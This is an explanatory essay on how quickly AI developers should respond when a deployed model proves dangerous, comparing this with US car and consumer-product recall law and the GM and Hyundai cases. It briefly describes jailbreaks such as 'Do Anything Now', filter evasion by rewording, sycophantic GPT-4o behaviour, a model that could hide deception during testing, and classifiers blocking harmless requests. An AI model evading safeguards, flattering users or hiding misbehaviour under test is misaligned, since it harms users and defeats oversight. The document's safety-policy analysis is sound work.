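# How fast and how well AI developers should act after a deployed model is found dangerous

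## What happens after a deployed model is found dangerous?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large models and deploy them, which means opening them to the public or to paying customers. Most of the strongest models are hosted, which means they run on computers the developer controls. People reach them through an app, a website or a programming interface (an API) that other companies use to build the model into their own products. Developers test models before release, but some dangers show up only in use. A permanent fix may then take weeks or months, and the developer has to decide what to do in the meantime.

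Makers of cars and household goods have worked for decades under recall laws that set deadlines for reporting a defect. Planning for dangerous AI models is newer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, found very little public work on the subject and wrote a response plan adapted from the way security teams handle computer break-ins. They expect testing before release to miss some problems, because testers cannot try every use the public will invent and some dangers appear only once a model meets real attackers or other software. A model capable of deception might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

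### What counts as dangerous

The most familiar case is a safeguard that fails. A safeguard is any measure, inside or around a model, meant to stop it from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously, and a jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past one. Some jailbreaks unlock only a single answer, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. The danger comes from the few users who look for such faults, which most users never notice.

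A model can also do harm with no attacker involved. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. People who asked it for personal advice got this behaviour without requesting it.

A deployed model may also have capabilities that nobody knew about at release. O'Brien and colleagues point out that outsiders keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, for instance by connecting them to other software or setting them up as agents that choose their own sub-tasks. In one of their scenarios, a company merely raises the number of prompts that users may send per hour. Home-made agents that used to stall after a few minutes start working, and someone uses them to destabilise a small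 country's government. Calling this a defect is awkward because the model works as its maker built it, and any repair also takes something away from honest users.

### From warning to closure

O'Brien and colleagues divide a response into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. A finer division is more useful for studying speed, because the causes of delay differ from step to step. The case in the table is invented.

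| Step | What happens | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Evidence of a danger reaches the developer | Day 0: a researcher emails the support desk a prompt that gets a hosted model to explain how to break into hospital networks. The email sits in a queue for four days. |
| Investigation | Staff check whether the danger is real and how bad it is | Day 4: an engineer tries the prompt three times, sees three refusals and closes the case. Day 11: the researcher sends logs showing that it works about one time in twenty. |
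| Determination | Someone with authority decides that a dangerous defect exists | Only the executives may restrict the product, and they next meet on day 14. |
| Interim mitigation | The developer reduces the danger until a permanent remedy is ready | Day 15: a filter blocks the prompt. Day 17: a reworded prompt gets through. Day 24: a broader filter stops the rewordings as well. |
| Permanent remedy | The developer repairs, retrains or replaces the model to remove the danger for good | Day 60: the retrained model is ready, after a wait for computing time. |
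| Verification | Tests show whether the remedy works and whether it broke anything else | Day 74: outside testers finish. Nobody had booked them in advance. |
| Closure | The developer lifts temporary restrictions and records what went wrong | Day 104: the last business customer leaves the old version, and the filter can come off. |

The engineer's mistake on day 4 is easy to make. A prompt that works one time in twenty will fail three times in a row about 86% of the time (0.95³). The engineer would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

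How a developer is organised affects how many days it loses before it determines that a model is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to settle in advance who may restrict a model and on what evidence. In one of their scenarios, the head of the security team shuts a model down before dawn while the chief executive is asleep. Some failures happen too fast for people to respond, so they also suggest letting some restrictions trigger automatically, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 through a software fault. Automatic restrictions produce false alarms, however, and staff who see too many of them stop treating alerts as emergencies.

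Many of the things companies do after an incident are not interim mitigation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts press reports of AI incidents by the response and counts apologies, investigations and stated plans as mitigation. That is reasonable for a catalogue of responses, but an apology does not reduce users' exposure. Closure also has limits. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that a retired system can continue to influence decisions and trust, and proposes a formal withdrawal report for high-stakes systems. In the invented case, anyone who copied the instructions in the first three weeks still has them.

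### Timeliness and adequacy

Timeliness is how soon the developer acts, and adequacy is whether the action protects anyone. The exposure window, the time between the first adequate warning and effective protection, depends on both.

The developer in the table could report a response time of four days, from the logs on day 11 to the filter on day 15. But the exposure window was 24 days. It began on day 0, because the first email already contained the prompt, and continued past day 15 because the first filter, though quick, was inadequate. If the developer had skipped filters and gone straight to retraining, the fix might have been fully adequate, but users would have waited at least 60 days for it.

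In real cases, it is harder to say when the developer had adequate warning. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025, concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was wrong, and finished replacing the model around Tuesday. This was roughly two days after it reached that conclusion and five days after the release began. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, and the company released it because the measured results looked good. The testers' remark was probably too vague to count as an adequate warning, but users' complaints over the weekend may have counted as one. Whether OpenAI acted quickly enough depends on which of these events its response is timed from.

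### Measures from mildest to strongest

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five groups, the mildest of which is limits on users. A developer can block particular people or organisations, or let only approved users, such as hospitals and power companies, keep access. This depends on knowing who the users are, which is difficult when they reach the model through another company's app.

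Frequency limits restrict how many prompts a user can send, how many calls to outside software the model can make, or how many people and applications can use it. They reduce the scale of a harm, for example by slowing a propaganda campaign, but they do little to stop a user from getting a weapon design that fits in one answer.

Limits on features or capabilities change what the model can do for all users. The developer can filter the model's outputs, reduce how much text it can take in at once, stop customers from training their own variants, restrict how much it can act without supervision, or try to train a dangerous ability out of it. Limits on use cases are more selective. The developer can ban high-stakes applications, offer a narrower version built for one task, or remove access to web browsing and other tools.

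The last group of responses is shutdown, which also comes in degrees. A developer can take the model off the market, along with earlier versions if they may share the fault. It can also cut the power to the machines, delete the model, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Neither product had been out long enough for other businesses to depend on it, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such decisions will get harder.

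The ranking is only rough, because even a seemingly mild restriction, such as shortening the text a model accepts, breaks every application that sends long prompts. The paper therefore recommends that developers arrange fallbacks with critical customers beforehand, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and write the right to restrict a model into their contracts.

### How the common fixes work, and how fast

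The quickest fix is usually to change the system prompt, a page or so of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before every conversation, because this only requires editing text. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o late on the Sunday, within hours of reaching its conclusion, and says the edit was meant to remove much of the harm quickly. The underlying model stays the same, so its tendencies remain and can resurface.

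A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version that the developer has kept. It requires no training, and the developer already knows how the old version behaves. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours because the company moved traffic over gradually to keep the service stable. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Some kinds take longer to put in place than others. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large developers, the simplest kind is an ordinary language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. It is easy to set up but slow and costly to run on every message, and attackers can evade it by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps. A probe reads the main model's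 internal calculations instead of its words. It is cheap and often quick to retrain, though each new model version generally needs its own. A classifier trained specifically for the task takes longer to develop.

Laboratory results suggest that developers can learn to block new attacks very quickly. In *Rapid Response* (2024), researchers retrained a filter on a single example of each type of jailbreak and cut the attacks' success rate more than fifteenfold. The filtered system also generally refused more harmless requests. A fix deployed in 2026 took longer and had the same side effect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a new classifier, trained between 12 and 30 June, that blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also stops more routine programming requests than before. Eighteen days is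 an upper limit on the training time, because Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the US government during that period.

Such false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block ambiguous requests with a wide margin, including some that are harmless, so that a jailbreak that slightly shifts the threshold still doesn't let dangerous requests through. In an emergency, a developer can quickly widen the margin, but this blocks more of its users' harmless requests.

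Retraining changes the model itself. The developer shows it examples of good answers, then has it write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. An emergency repair could presumably be faster than these routine updates, but each new model needs fresh testing, since the sycophantic version was itself a routine update. Retraining also may not last. The Frontier Model Forum says that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, and that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo that safety training.

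Switching off a hosted model takes almost no time, so engineering is seldom what delays a withdrawal. On the evening of 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after a US government order, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent the model a greeting every minute. One greeting got a friendly reply, and the next, about a minute later, got an error message recommending an older model.

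### Why compare models with cars?

Product recalls are a useful comparison because, as with AI models, the product is already in many hands, its maker knows more about the fault than its users do, and a proper repair takes time and money. Recalls also have a long record. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), a study of how AI models feed into other products, notes that US authorities have recalled more than 390 million cars since Congress passed the vehicle safety act of 1966. When a brake part proves faulty, an established procedure traces the cars that contain it. By contrast, *Ecosystem Graphs* expresses no confidence that a faulty AI model would lead even to a broad warning to the businesses that had built on it.

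The first difference from a car recall is how the fix reaches users. A recalled car stays dangerous until its owner brings it to a garage, and some owners never do. The developer of a hosted model can change it for every user at once. This is a reason to give AI developers shorter deadlines than car makers get, though withdrawing the model also takes it away from every user at the same moment.

Model faults also differ from car faults. A mechanic can inspect a brake line for cracks, but a model's faults are often statistical, like a prompt that works one time in twenty, and people search for them on purpose. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, found that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance, that would be about 7% per attempt,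 and an attacker with fifty attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but more attempts still improve an attacker's chances, so a failure rate that would look tolerable for an accident is poor protection against someone who can keep trying. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and its draft scale for rating them allows for some that it expects to take a long time to patch. Replacing a cracked brake line fixes the fault, but attackers can look for ways around a new classifier, and a detailed public notice, which protects car owners, may show them how to attack the model.

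The comparison fails altogether for open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer, and some developers publish them for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall them after that. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update but not its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can take the files down, which amounts to a stop sale, but existing copies keep working and their holders can remove any filter that came with them. Someone who downloaded a model for its dangerous abilities also doesn't want it fixed, whereas the owner of a car with bad brakes wants the repair.

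O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their plan for this reason, but open models still affect it. The 2025 update estimated that they were less than a year behind the leading closed models. A developer that withdraws a hosted model over a dangerous capability may therefore gain only months before a similar model is free to download.

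## How long does recall law give a company to act?

US recall law gives companies a few days to report a dangerous defect and, for cars, about two months more to warn owners. It sets no fixed deadline for a permanent remedy. The reporting deadlines for cars and household goods differ in length and, more importantly, in when they start. Car makers must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. Makers of most household goods must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably points to a hazard, whatever they have decided about that information.

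### Vehicles: the clock starts with a decision

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* (49 U.S.C. 30118), a manufacturer must notify the government, owners and dealers once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. NHTSA can also reach that conclusion itself. It announces an initial decision, hears the manufacturer's arguments, and may then make a final decision and order a recall. The section puts no time limit on the manufacturer's decision or on NHTSA's.

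The deadlines become firm once the manufacturer decides that a defect exists. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) allows five working days to file a first report. This report can be short, but it must name the manufacturer, identify the vehicles, and describe the defect and its risk. The manufacturer can add other details later, each within five working days of confirming it, so it can't justify delaying the first report until it understands everything.

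NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* gives the manufacturer 60 days from filing its report to write to owners. If no remedy exists by then, it must write anyway, and write again "within a reasonable time" once there is one. The first letter must describe any precautions that make a failure less likely before the repair. If the repair is months away, those precautions may be an owner's only interim mitigation. NHTSA can order an earlier mailing date, taking into account how severe the risk is, whether owners can do anything about it and how long the remedy will take. The manufacturer must notify dealers within three business days of the report if the threat is immediate and substantial and the notice is electronic.

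Manufacturers probably get 60 days partly because they notify owners by mail. They look up owners in state registration records, show NHTSA a draft of the letter at least five business days before mailing, and send the letters first class. In December 2015 Congress gave NHTSA 270 days to add electronic notice. More than nine years later, NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025) was still a proposal, and it would have given manufacturers another year after the final rule to comply. Many manufacturers already send electronic notices voluntarily.

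Sales of new cars can stop well before the letters to owners go out. Under section 30120 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, a dealer who has received the manufacturer's notice may advertise an affected new car but may not deliver it until it is fixed. Rental companies have to stop renting affected cars within 24 hours of receiving the notice, or 48 hours if it covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. Before the permanent remedy is available, they may start again only if they have made a temporary alteration, specified in the notice, that will "eliminate the safety risk." Private owners can keep driving. The developer of a hosted AI model is in much the same position as a rental company, because it still controls every copy of the product.

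Deadlines for the repair itself are much less strict. The manufacturer chooses whether to repair the car, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair and hasn't fixed the car adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, the delay is prima facie evidence that it took unreasonably long. Unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, it then owes the owner a replacement or a refund. NHTSA can extend the 60 days for good cause.

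But a visit before the manufacturer's announced repair date does not start the 60 days. Section 30119 of the U.S. Code defines that date as the earliest on which the manufacturer can reasonably expect to have parts and facilities. NHTSA may reject the date, but there is no limit on how late it can be. An owner whose replacement part is a year away could therefore wait a year before the 60 days begin.

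NHTSA can order a manufacturer to speed up its recall repairs, a power it put into effect with *Motor Vehicle Safety; Acceleration of Manufacturer's Remedy Program*. It must find that the existing programme is unlikely to finish in a reasonable time, that the delay risks serious injury or death, and that extra parts suppliers or repair shops could reasonably speed up the work. This power is useful when a known repair is in short supply, but it does little when engineers have not yet worked out what the repair should be.

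### Consumer products: the clock starts with information

For household goods, section 2064 of title 15 of the U.S. Code requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) of certain dangers, even if nobody has been hurt. The duty arises when a firm obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

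CPSC interprets the duty to report "immediately" as meaning within 24 hours. If the information is not clearly reportable, the firm may investigate first, normally for no more than ten days, though it can argue that it reasonably needed longer. The firm is not guaranteed the full ten days. If it finds strong evidence on the third day, the 24 hours start then. CPSC also considers five days the longest reasonable time for information to get from the employee who receives it to the officer responsible for reporting. Weekends and holidays do not count towards any of these periods.

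The word "defect" covers more than manufacturing mistakes. CPSC gives the example of a kite made of electrically conductive material, which can electrocute someone if it is long enough to tangle in a power line while still within reach from the ground. The kite is defective even though the factory made it as designed and the material adds to its beauty. A kitchen knife is not defective, because it has to be sharp to work and its usefulness outweighs the risk. For products in between, CPSC considers how useful and necessary the product is, who is exposed, how obvious the danger is and how foreseeable misuse is. AI developers face a similar problem with a model that finds software flaws for both defenders and attackers.

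In the ordinary process, CPSC staff have no fixed deadline for investigating the report and making a preliminary determination about the hazard. Most remedies are voluntary. The firm signs a corrective action plan that describes the remedy and any instructions for using the product in the meantime, but the plan is not legally binding. CPSC can order a firm to stop distributing a product, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund it, but normally only after a hearing. For an imminent hazard, it can go to court and issue its orders without a hearing.

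Firms that want to move faster can apply for the Fast Track programme. In exchange for a recall, CPSC refrains from officially finding the product defective, according to the product-safety lawyer Jonathan Judge in *Falling off the Fast Track* (2015). According to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*, the firm needs a corrective plan that it can put into action within 20 working days. The plan must include a joint press release, arrangements for handling returned goods, and either a full refund or a fully tested repair or replacement. A firm that cannot design and test a repair in that time can therefore still qualify by offering full refunds.

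In a 2018 description of the programme, CPSC counts the 20 days from the firm's initial report and also requires the firm to stop sale and distribution immediately. This protects people who would otherwise have bought the product, but not those who already own it, who may hear nothing until the firm announces the recall.

### The deadlines together

| Trigger | Length | What the company must do | What remains open-ended |
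|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles** | | | |
| Manufacturer determines that a defect is safety-related | 5 working days | Report to NHTSA | How long the manufacturer takes to decide |
| Manufacturer files the report, and the threat is immediate and substantial | 3 business days (5 if the notice is not electronic) | Notify dealers, who must then stop delivering affected new cars | Timing for less urgent defects, which follows a schedule the manufacturer submits |
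| Manufacturer files the report | 60 days | Write to owners | The second letter, due "within a reasonable time" once a remedy exists |
| Rental company receives the notice | 24 hours (48 if it covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles) | Stop renting affected cars | How long the cars stay parked |
| Owner brings the car in on or after the announced repair date | 60 days | Repair it adequately, or face a presumption of unreasonable delay | The repair date itself |
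| **Consumer products** | | | |
| An employee who can see its significance receives the information | 5 working days | Get it to the officer responsible for reporting | Little, since CPSC treats the employee's knowledge as the firm's |
| The information is not clearly reportable | 10 working days | Investigate | Extra time, if the firm can show that it was reasonable |
| The information reasonably supports the conclusion that a hazard exists | 24 hours | Report to CPSC | When CPSC decides whether the hazard is substantial |
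| Firm joins Fast Track | Immediately | Stop sale and distribution | When CPSC approves the remedy |
| Firm on Fast Track files its initial report | 20 working days | Be ready to carry out the corrective plan | How many owners respond, and when |

### One faulty battery under both laws

Suppose a company puts the same battery pack into a small electric car and a cordless lawnmower. On Monday 2 March 2026 one of its service engineers learns that a pack caught fire while charging. On Thursday 12 March the company's laboratory reproduces the fire and traces it to the pack's design. Recall law sets different deadlines for the car and the lawnmower.

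| | Lawnmower, on Fast Track | Car, prompt determination | Car, late determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reproduces the fire | 12 March | 12 March | 12 March |
| Company determines that a safety defect exists | Not needed to start the clock | 12 March | 28 May |
| Report due | 13 March | 19 March | 4 June |
| New sales stop | 13 March | By 24 March | By 9 June |
| Owners hear of the danger | About 10 April | By 18 May | By 3 August |

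The lawnmower report is due the day after the laboratory result. If the laboratory had been slower, CPSC's time allowances would have run out on 24 March, even if the company had used each one in full, one after another. The information should have reached the responsible officer by 9 March, the investigation should have ended by 23 March, and the company would have had to report any reportable finding to CPSC the next day.

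For the car, the third column assumes that the company's safety committee meets on the day of the laboratory result and calls the defect an immediate threat. In the last column, the committee asks for more tests and decides eleven weeks later. This delays every later date by eleven weeks, but the company still meets every deadline that runs from its determination.

If the first fire counts as adequate warning, existing owners are exposed for about 39 days with the lawnmower, 77 days with the car after a prompt determination, and 154 days after the late one. These figures assume the company uses all the time it has and that owners follow the advice at once, for example by not charging the car indoors.

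They also leave out the permanent remedy. If the company announces that replacement packs for the car will be available from 1 September, an owner who visits the garage in May has no claim based on the 60-day repair period. An owner who brings the car in on 8 September can rely on the presumption if the garage still has not repaired it adequately by 7 November, eight months after the first fire. The lawnmower's owner could have had a refund in April, though a refund is easier to arrange for a lawnmower than for a car.

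### Putting off the determination

The weak point of the vehicle rules is that a company can postpone its deadlines by postponing its decision. It has a financial reason to wait, because after a determination it must stop delivering new cars, write to owners and make repairs for free. The extra tests in the example might be a sincere attempt to understand the fault or a way to keep selling cars for another eleven weeks, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

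Vehicle law has some protection against this. The words "in good faith" give NHTSA grounds to challenge a manufacturer that refuses to draw an obvious conclusion, but they set no deadline for doing so. A defect report must also include a chronology of the events that led to the determination, including when warranty claims and field reports arrived. In the example, the company would have to list the fire on 2 March and the laboratory result on 12 March, and NHTSA could ask what it was doing until 28 May. The chronology may support a penalty, but it would come too late to warn anyone in March.

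NHTSA also collects evidence of its own. Until 2000 it relied mainly on consumer complaints and manufacturers' technical bulletins, which Congress concluded was not enough. Larger manufacturers now report every quarter on deaths and injuries, property damage, complaints, warranty claims and problems their own staff have found, as NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting, and Motor Vehicle and Equipment Recall* (2013) describes. NHTSA can notice a cluster of fires in these figures and open an investigation without waiting for the manufacturer to decide anything. But quarterly figures are slow for an urgent danger. The battery fire on 2 March would appear only after the quarter ended on 31 March, and much of the data consists of counts by component, so a single fire could easily go unnoticed. Even if NHTSA noticed it, it would have to investigate and hear the manufacturer's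 side before it could order a recall.

CPSC's rules address the problem more directly because the deadline does not depend on the company's decision. Under the principle of imputed knowledge, CPSC treats a firm as having received a complaint when an employee capable of understanding its significance receives it. A firm therefore cannot claim ignorance on the grounds that an engineer never told the chief executive.

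CPSC also treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would know, including what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. Lawyers usually call this constructive knowledge. At the end of the ten working days, CPSC assumes the firm knows everything a reasonable, expeditious and diligent investigation would have found, whether or not it carried one out, so a firm can't gain time by leaving complaints unread.

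The invented jailbreak in the previous section shows how much this could matter for AI. Convincing logs arrived on day 11, but the executives made no determination until day 14. A rule like CPSC's would have required a report by day 12 (ignoring weekends). Even without the logs, the engineer's three tries on day 4 would have protected the developer only until about day 18, ten working days later, because a diligent investigation would have run the prompt often enough to see it work.

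Even under an objective standard, firms may honestly disagree about what a reasonable person would conclude. CPSC therefore advises them to report "when in doubt." It explains in its regulations that when a defect first appears, usually nobody knows how many people are exposed or how badly they could be hurt, so a firm that waits for good estimates of the risk will report late.

This advice is easier to follow because a firm may report a possible defect while denying that there is one. CPSC generally cannot make the report public unless the firm agrees, the case leads to a formal complaint or settlement, or CPSC publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure. Many reports lead to no corrective action because staff conclude that the defect does not create a substantial hazard. If a remedy is needed, staff count prompt reporting in the firm's favour when they assess its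 plan.

The drawback is that CPSC has to sort through reports about products that turn out to be fine. Spending some staff time on needless reports seems reasonable when the danger is serious, because a missing report leaves people exposed. The firm can also tell CPSC about a problem before deciding whether a recall is necessary. In the vehicle system, the duty to report a defect arises together with the duty to recall, so a manufacturer that is unsure whether it must recall has a reason to delay reporting.

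### Does an automatic stop sale discourage reports?

Judge objects to the Fast Track condition because part of this advantage could disappear if reporting itself led to a halt in sales. Companies often report out of caution, while they are still investigating and may well find the product safe. Stopping sales can ruin a small company, or one that sells a few expensive items. If companies learn that a report may shut down a product line, those with borderline cases will keep quiet, and the public will be less safe.

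Judge also objects that CPSC staff often demanded a stop sale before they had approved the firm's remedy or set a recall date, which could leave the firm waiting for weeks. If the two sides failed to agree, the firm could leave the programme and perhaps take no corrective action. Judge concludes that a well-advised company has little reason to stop selling before it knows what it will get in return.

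CPSC published a response under a title to the effect that stop sales were nothing new. A better answer is that reporting and joining Fast Track are separate steps. The duty to report applies to everyone, while Fast Track is voluntary and meant for firms ready to recall. A company that really doubts whether its product is defective can report it, deny the defect and keep investigating on the ordinary route. A company on Fast Track has already offered to take the product back, so it is hard to justify selling more units to people who will need a refund or repair within weeks. A firm that fails to report at all breaks the law and risks civil or even criminal penalties.

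This answers most of the first objection. But a company may still fear that any report will bring pressure to stop selling, and it may want to avoid an official finding of defect so much that Fast Track does not feel optional. Judge gives no figures on whether reports fell after CPSC began insisting on stop sales, so the size of the effect is unknown. Carmakers have a similar incentive. The ban on delivering new cars follows the manufacturer's own determination and notice, so a manufacturer can keep selling by delaying the determination.

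Judge's complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. The programme gives the firm 20 working days to have a plan ready but sets no deadline for CPSC to approve it, so a stop sale meant to be brief can drag on through no fault of the firm. The obvious fix is to keep the immediate halt and give CPSC a date by which it must approve the remedy, reject it with reasons, or let sales resume. A firm in a borderline case could then at least estimate what joining the programme would cost, and buyers would still be protected from the first day.

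## What happens to companies that recall too late?

On 31 January 2014, General Motors (GM) decided to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. It reported the defect to NHTSA five working days later, on 7 February. Hyundai also took five working days to report each of two engine recalls, in 2015 and 2017. All three reports were on time when counted from the companies' own decisions, but NHTSA treated them as late. GM also faced criminal charges.

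NHTSA counts the deadline from an earlier date than the companies did. The *Consent Order* with Hyundai, the 2020 settlement over the engines, sets it at five working days after a manufacturer "knew or should have known" of a safety defect. This standard is close to CPSC's for household goods, and it gives a carmaker that delays its determination less protection than the statute's wording suggests. But NHTSA applied it years after the event, once its investigators had worked out who knew what.

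### The GM ignition switch

GM sold several small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, in which the ignition key could slip out of the "Run" position when the driver's knee bumped it. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that fires the airbags shut down. GM admitted the events in this table as part of its criminal settlement, which prosecutors attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

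| Date | What GM knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | The supplier's tests show that the switch turns too easily. The engineer in charge approves it anyway. |
| March 2005 | GM closes the first of six engineering inquiries into the problem without changing anything. |
| June 2005 | Two safety executives find that a knee can switch off a Cobalt. GM tells a newspaper that this is not a safety issue. |
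| April 2006 | The same engineer puts a stiffer switch into new cars but keeps the old part number. |
| Spring 2007 | NHTSA asks GM about airbags that failed to open. A police officer and Indiana University researchers have each linked a fatal crash to the key's position. |
| Summer 2011 | GM assigns an investigator to the airbag failures. |
| May 2012 | Measurements at a salvage yard confirm that most of the older cars have switches below GM's specification. |
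| June 2013 | A 23-year-old man dies in Quebec when the airbag in his Cobalt fails to open. |
| November 2013 | The problem enters GM's formal recall process. |
| February 2014 | GM reports the defect to NHTSA. |

For the first ten years, GM's main failure was misclassifying the problem. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how engineers, safety investigators and lawyers all treated the cars' stalling as a "customer satisfaction" issue. Fixes for such issues had to justify their cost, so engineers turned down a better key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. A manager working on the Cobalt argued that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that cost should not matter, but colleagues overruled him.

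Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, attributed much of this to ignorance. He told a Senate committee that the engineers studying the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise the airbags would fail (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). Other GM employees had understood since 2001 that the airbag module loses power when the key is turned out of "Run", but that knowledge did not reach the people investigating the stalls.

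The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) rejects this account as a corporate defence against criminal charges. The group argues that Valukas left out evidence that GM's top management did regard stalling as a safety defect. Some facts GM later admitted support the critics. A manager deliberately kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers so that NHTSA would not notice it. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for a separate steering fault and accepted that loss of power steering was, on its own, a safety defect. The ignition switch caused the same loss, among other failures. Ignorance about the airbags may explain the 2005 decisions, but not why nobody reclassified the switch in 2010.

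GM's training may have made such warnings less clear. In slides from 2008, reproduced in NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with GM, the company told staff to avoid speculation and "judgmental adjectives" when writing about faults. It listed "This is a safety and security issue" among comments that do not help to solve problems. Asking for facts is reasonable, since a report that the wipers stop after four seconds is more useful than one that calls them scary. But an employee who follows the advice leaves out the judgement that the fault is dangerous, which is what a recall committee most needs to hear.

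The unchanged part number delayed the investigation further. Investigators could not see why newer Cobalts had fewer airbag failures when the switch appeared to be the same, and the engineer who had changed it denied doing so. A lawyer for a dead driver's family discovered the change in 2013 by comparing X-rays of two switches. A developer that alters a hosted model without changing its version name could confuse its own investigators in the same way.

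### Waiting for the remedy

By May 2012, GM's investigators knew the cause well enough to act, but the company still delayed. That July, a newly hired GM lawyer asked why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues said the engineers had not yet devised a fix. Over the following months, staff met infrequently, outside the regular recall process. They wanted an affordable repair that customers would like, enough parts in stock, and a full explanation of why newer cars were unaffected.

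As late as December 2013, the director running the recall process warned against announcing a defect that GM could not yet repair. The warning had some basis, since owners would learn that their airbags might fail and then have to wait for parts. But recall law requires a carmaker to write to owners even when it has no remedy, and GM could already offer them a way to reduce the risk while they waited. Since 2005 it had told dealers to advise customers who complained to take unnecessary items off their key rings. It also supplied an insert that made the key harder to knock out of place, but only about 430 customers received one in nine years. GM could have sent the key-ring advice to every owner in May 2012, since this required no new parts.

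In November 2013, GM showed NHTSA that its average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall had fallen from 160 days in 2008 to 84 in 2012. GM did not mention the ignition switch, which had by then been under formal investigation for about 804 days. An average can improve while the most dangerous case remains unresolved, so a developer that publishes its typical response time should also publish its slowest.

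GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from opening. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reports at least 124 deaths linked to the switch. Only one of GM's 15 occurred between spring 2012 and the recall, the period covered by the criminal charge of concealment. The other 14 came earlier, while GM still mistakenly called the fault an inconvenience, so by GM's count that mistake led to far more deaths than the concealment did. During the concealment period, about 800 people also bought used cars that GM had certified as safe but that had the faulty switch.

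GM paid NHTSA $35 million in 2014, the legal maximum for a related series of violations. In 2015 it forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company complies with the terms.

### Hyundai's brakes and engines

In 2012 a parts supplier warned GM and Hyundai that a brake fluid common in Korea could let parts of the brake system corrode. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with Hyundai, GM recalled cars in 67 foreign countries that year. In the United States, GM notified customers and sent dealers a bulletin explaining the danger. Hyundai waited until March 2013, then told its American dealers to change the fluid without telling them why, and did not notify owners.

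NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2013, after Hyundai owners complained of weak brakes. Hyundai promised a recall the next day. It had known the cause and the remedy for months and had only to call the problem a safety defect. Owners reported six collisions and two minor injuries. Hyundai admitted reporting the defect late and paid a $17.35 million penalty, the maximum until Congress's increase to $35 million took effect in October 2013.

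The engine case began with metal debris left over from manufacturing, which could starve the bearings of oil until the engine failed. Hyundai changed its cleaning process in April 2012, while warranty claims came in from cars already on the road. When NHTSA raised the problem in June 2015, Hyundai replied that it was not a safety issue, because most drivers heard a loud knocking or saw a warning light and brought the car in. NHTSA was worried about cars stalling at speed. In September, Hyundai recalled its 2011 and 2012 Sonatas. For the 2013 and 2014 Sonatas, it only extended the engine warranty, which pays for a new engine after a failure but does not warn the driver beforehand. It recalled those cars in March 2017, along with a second model.

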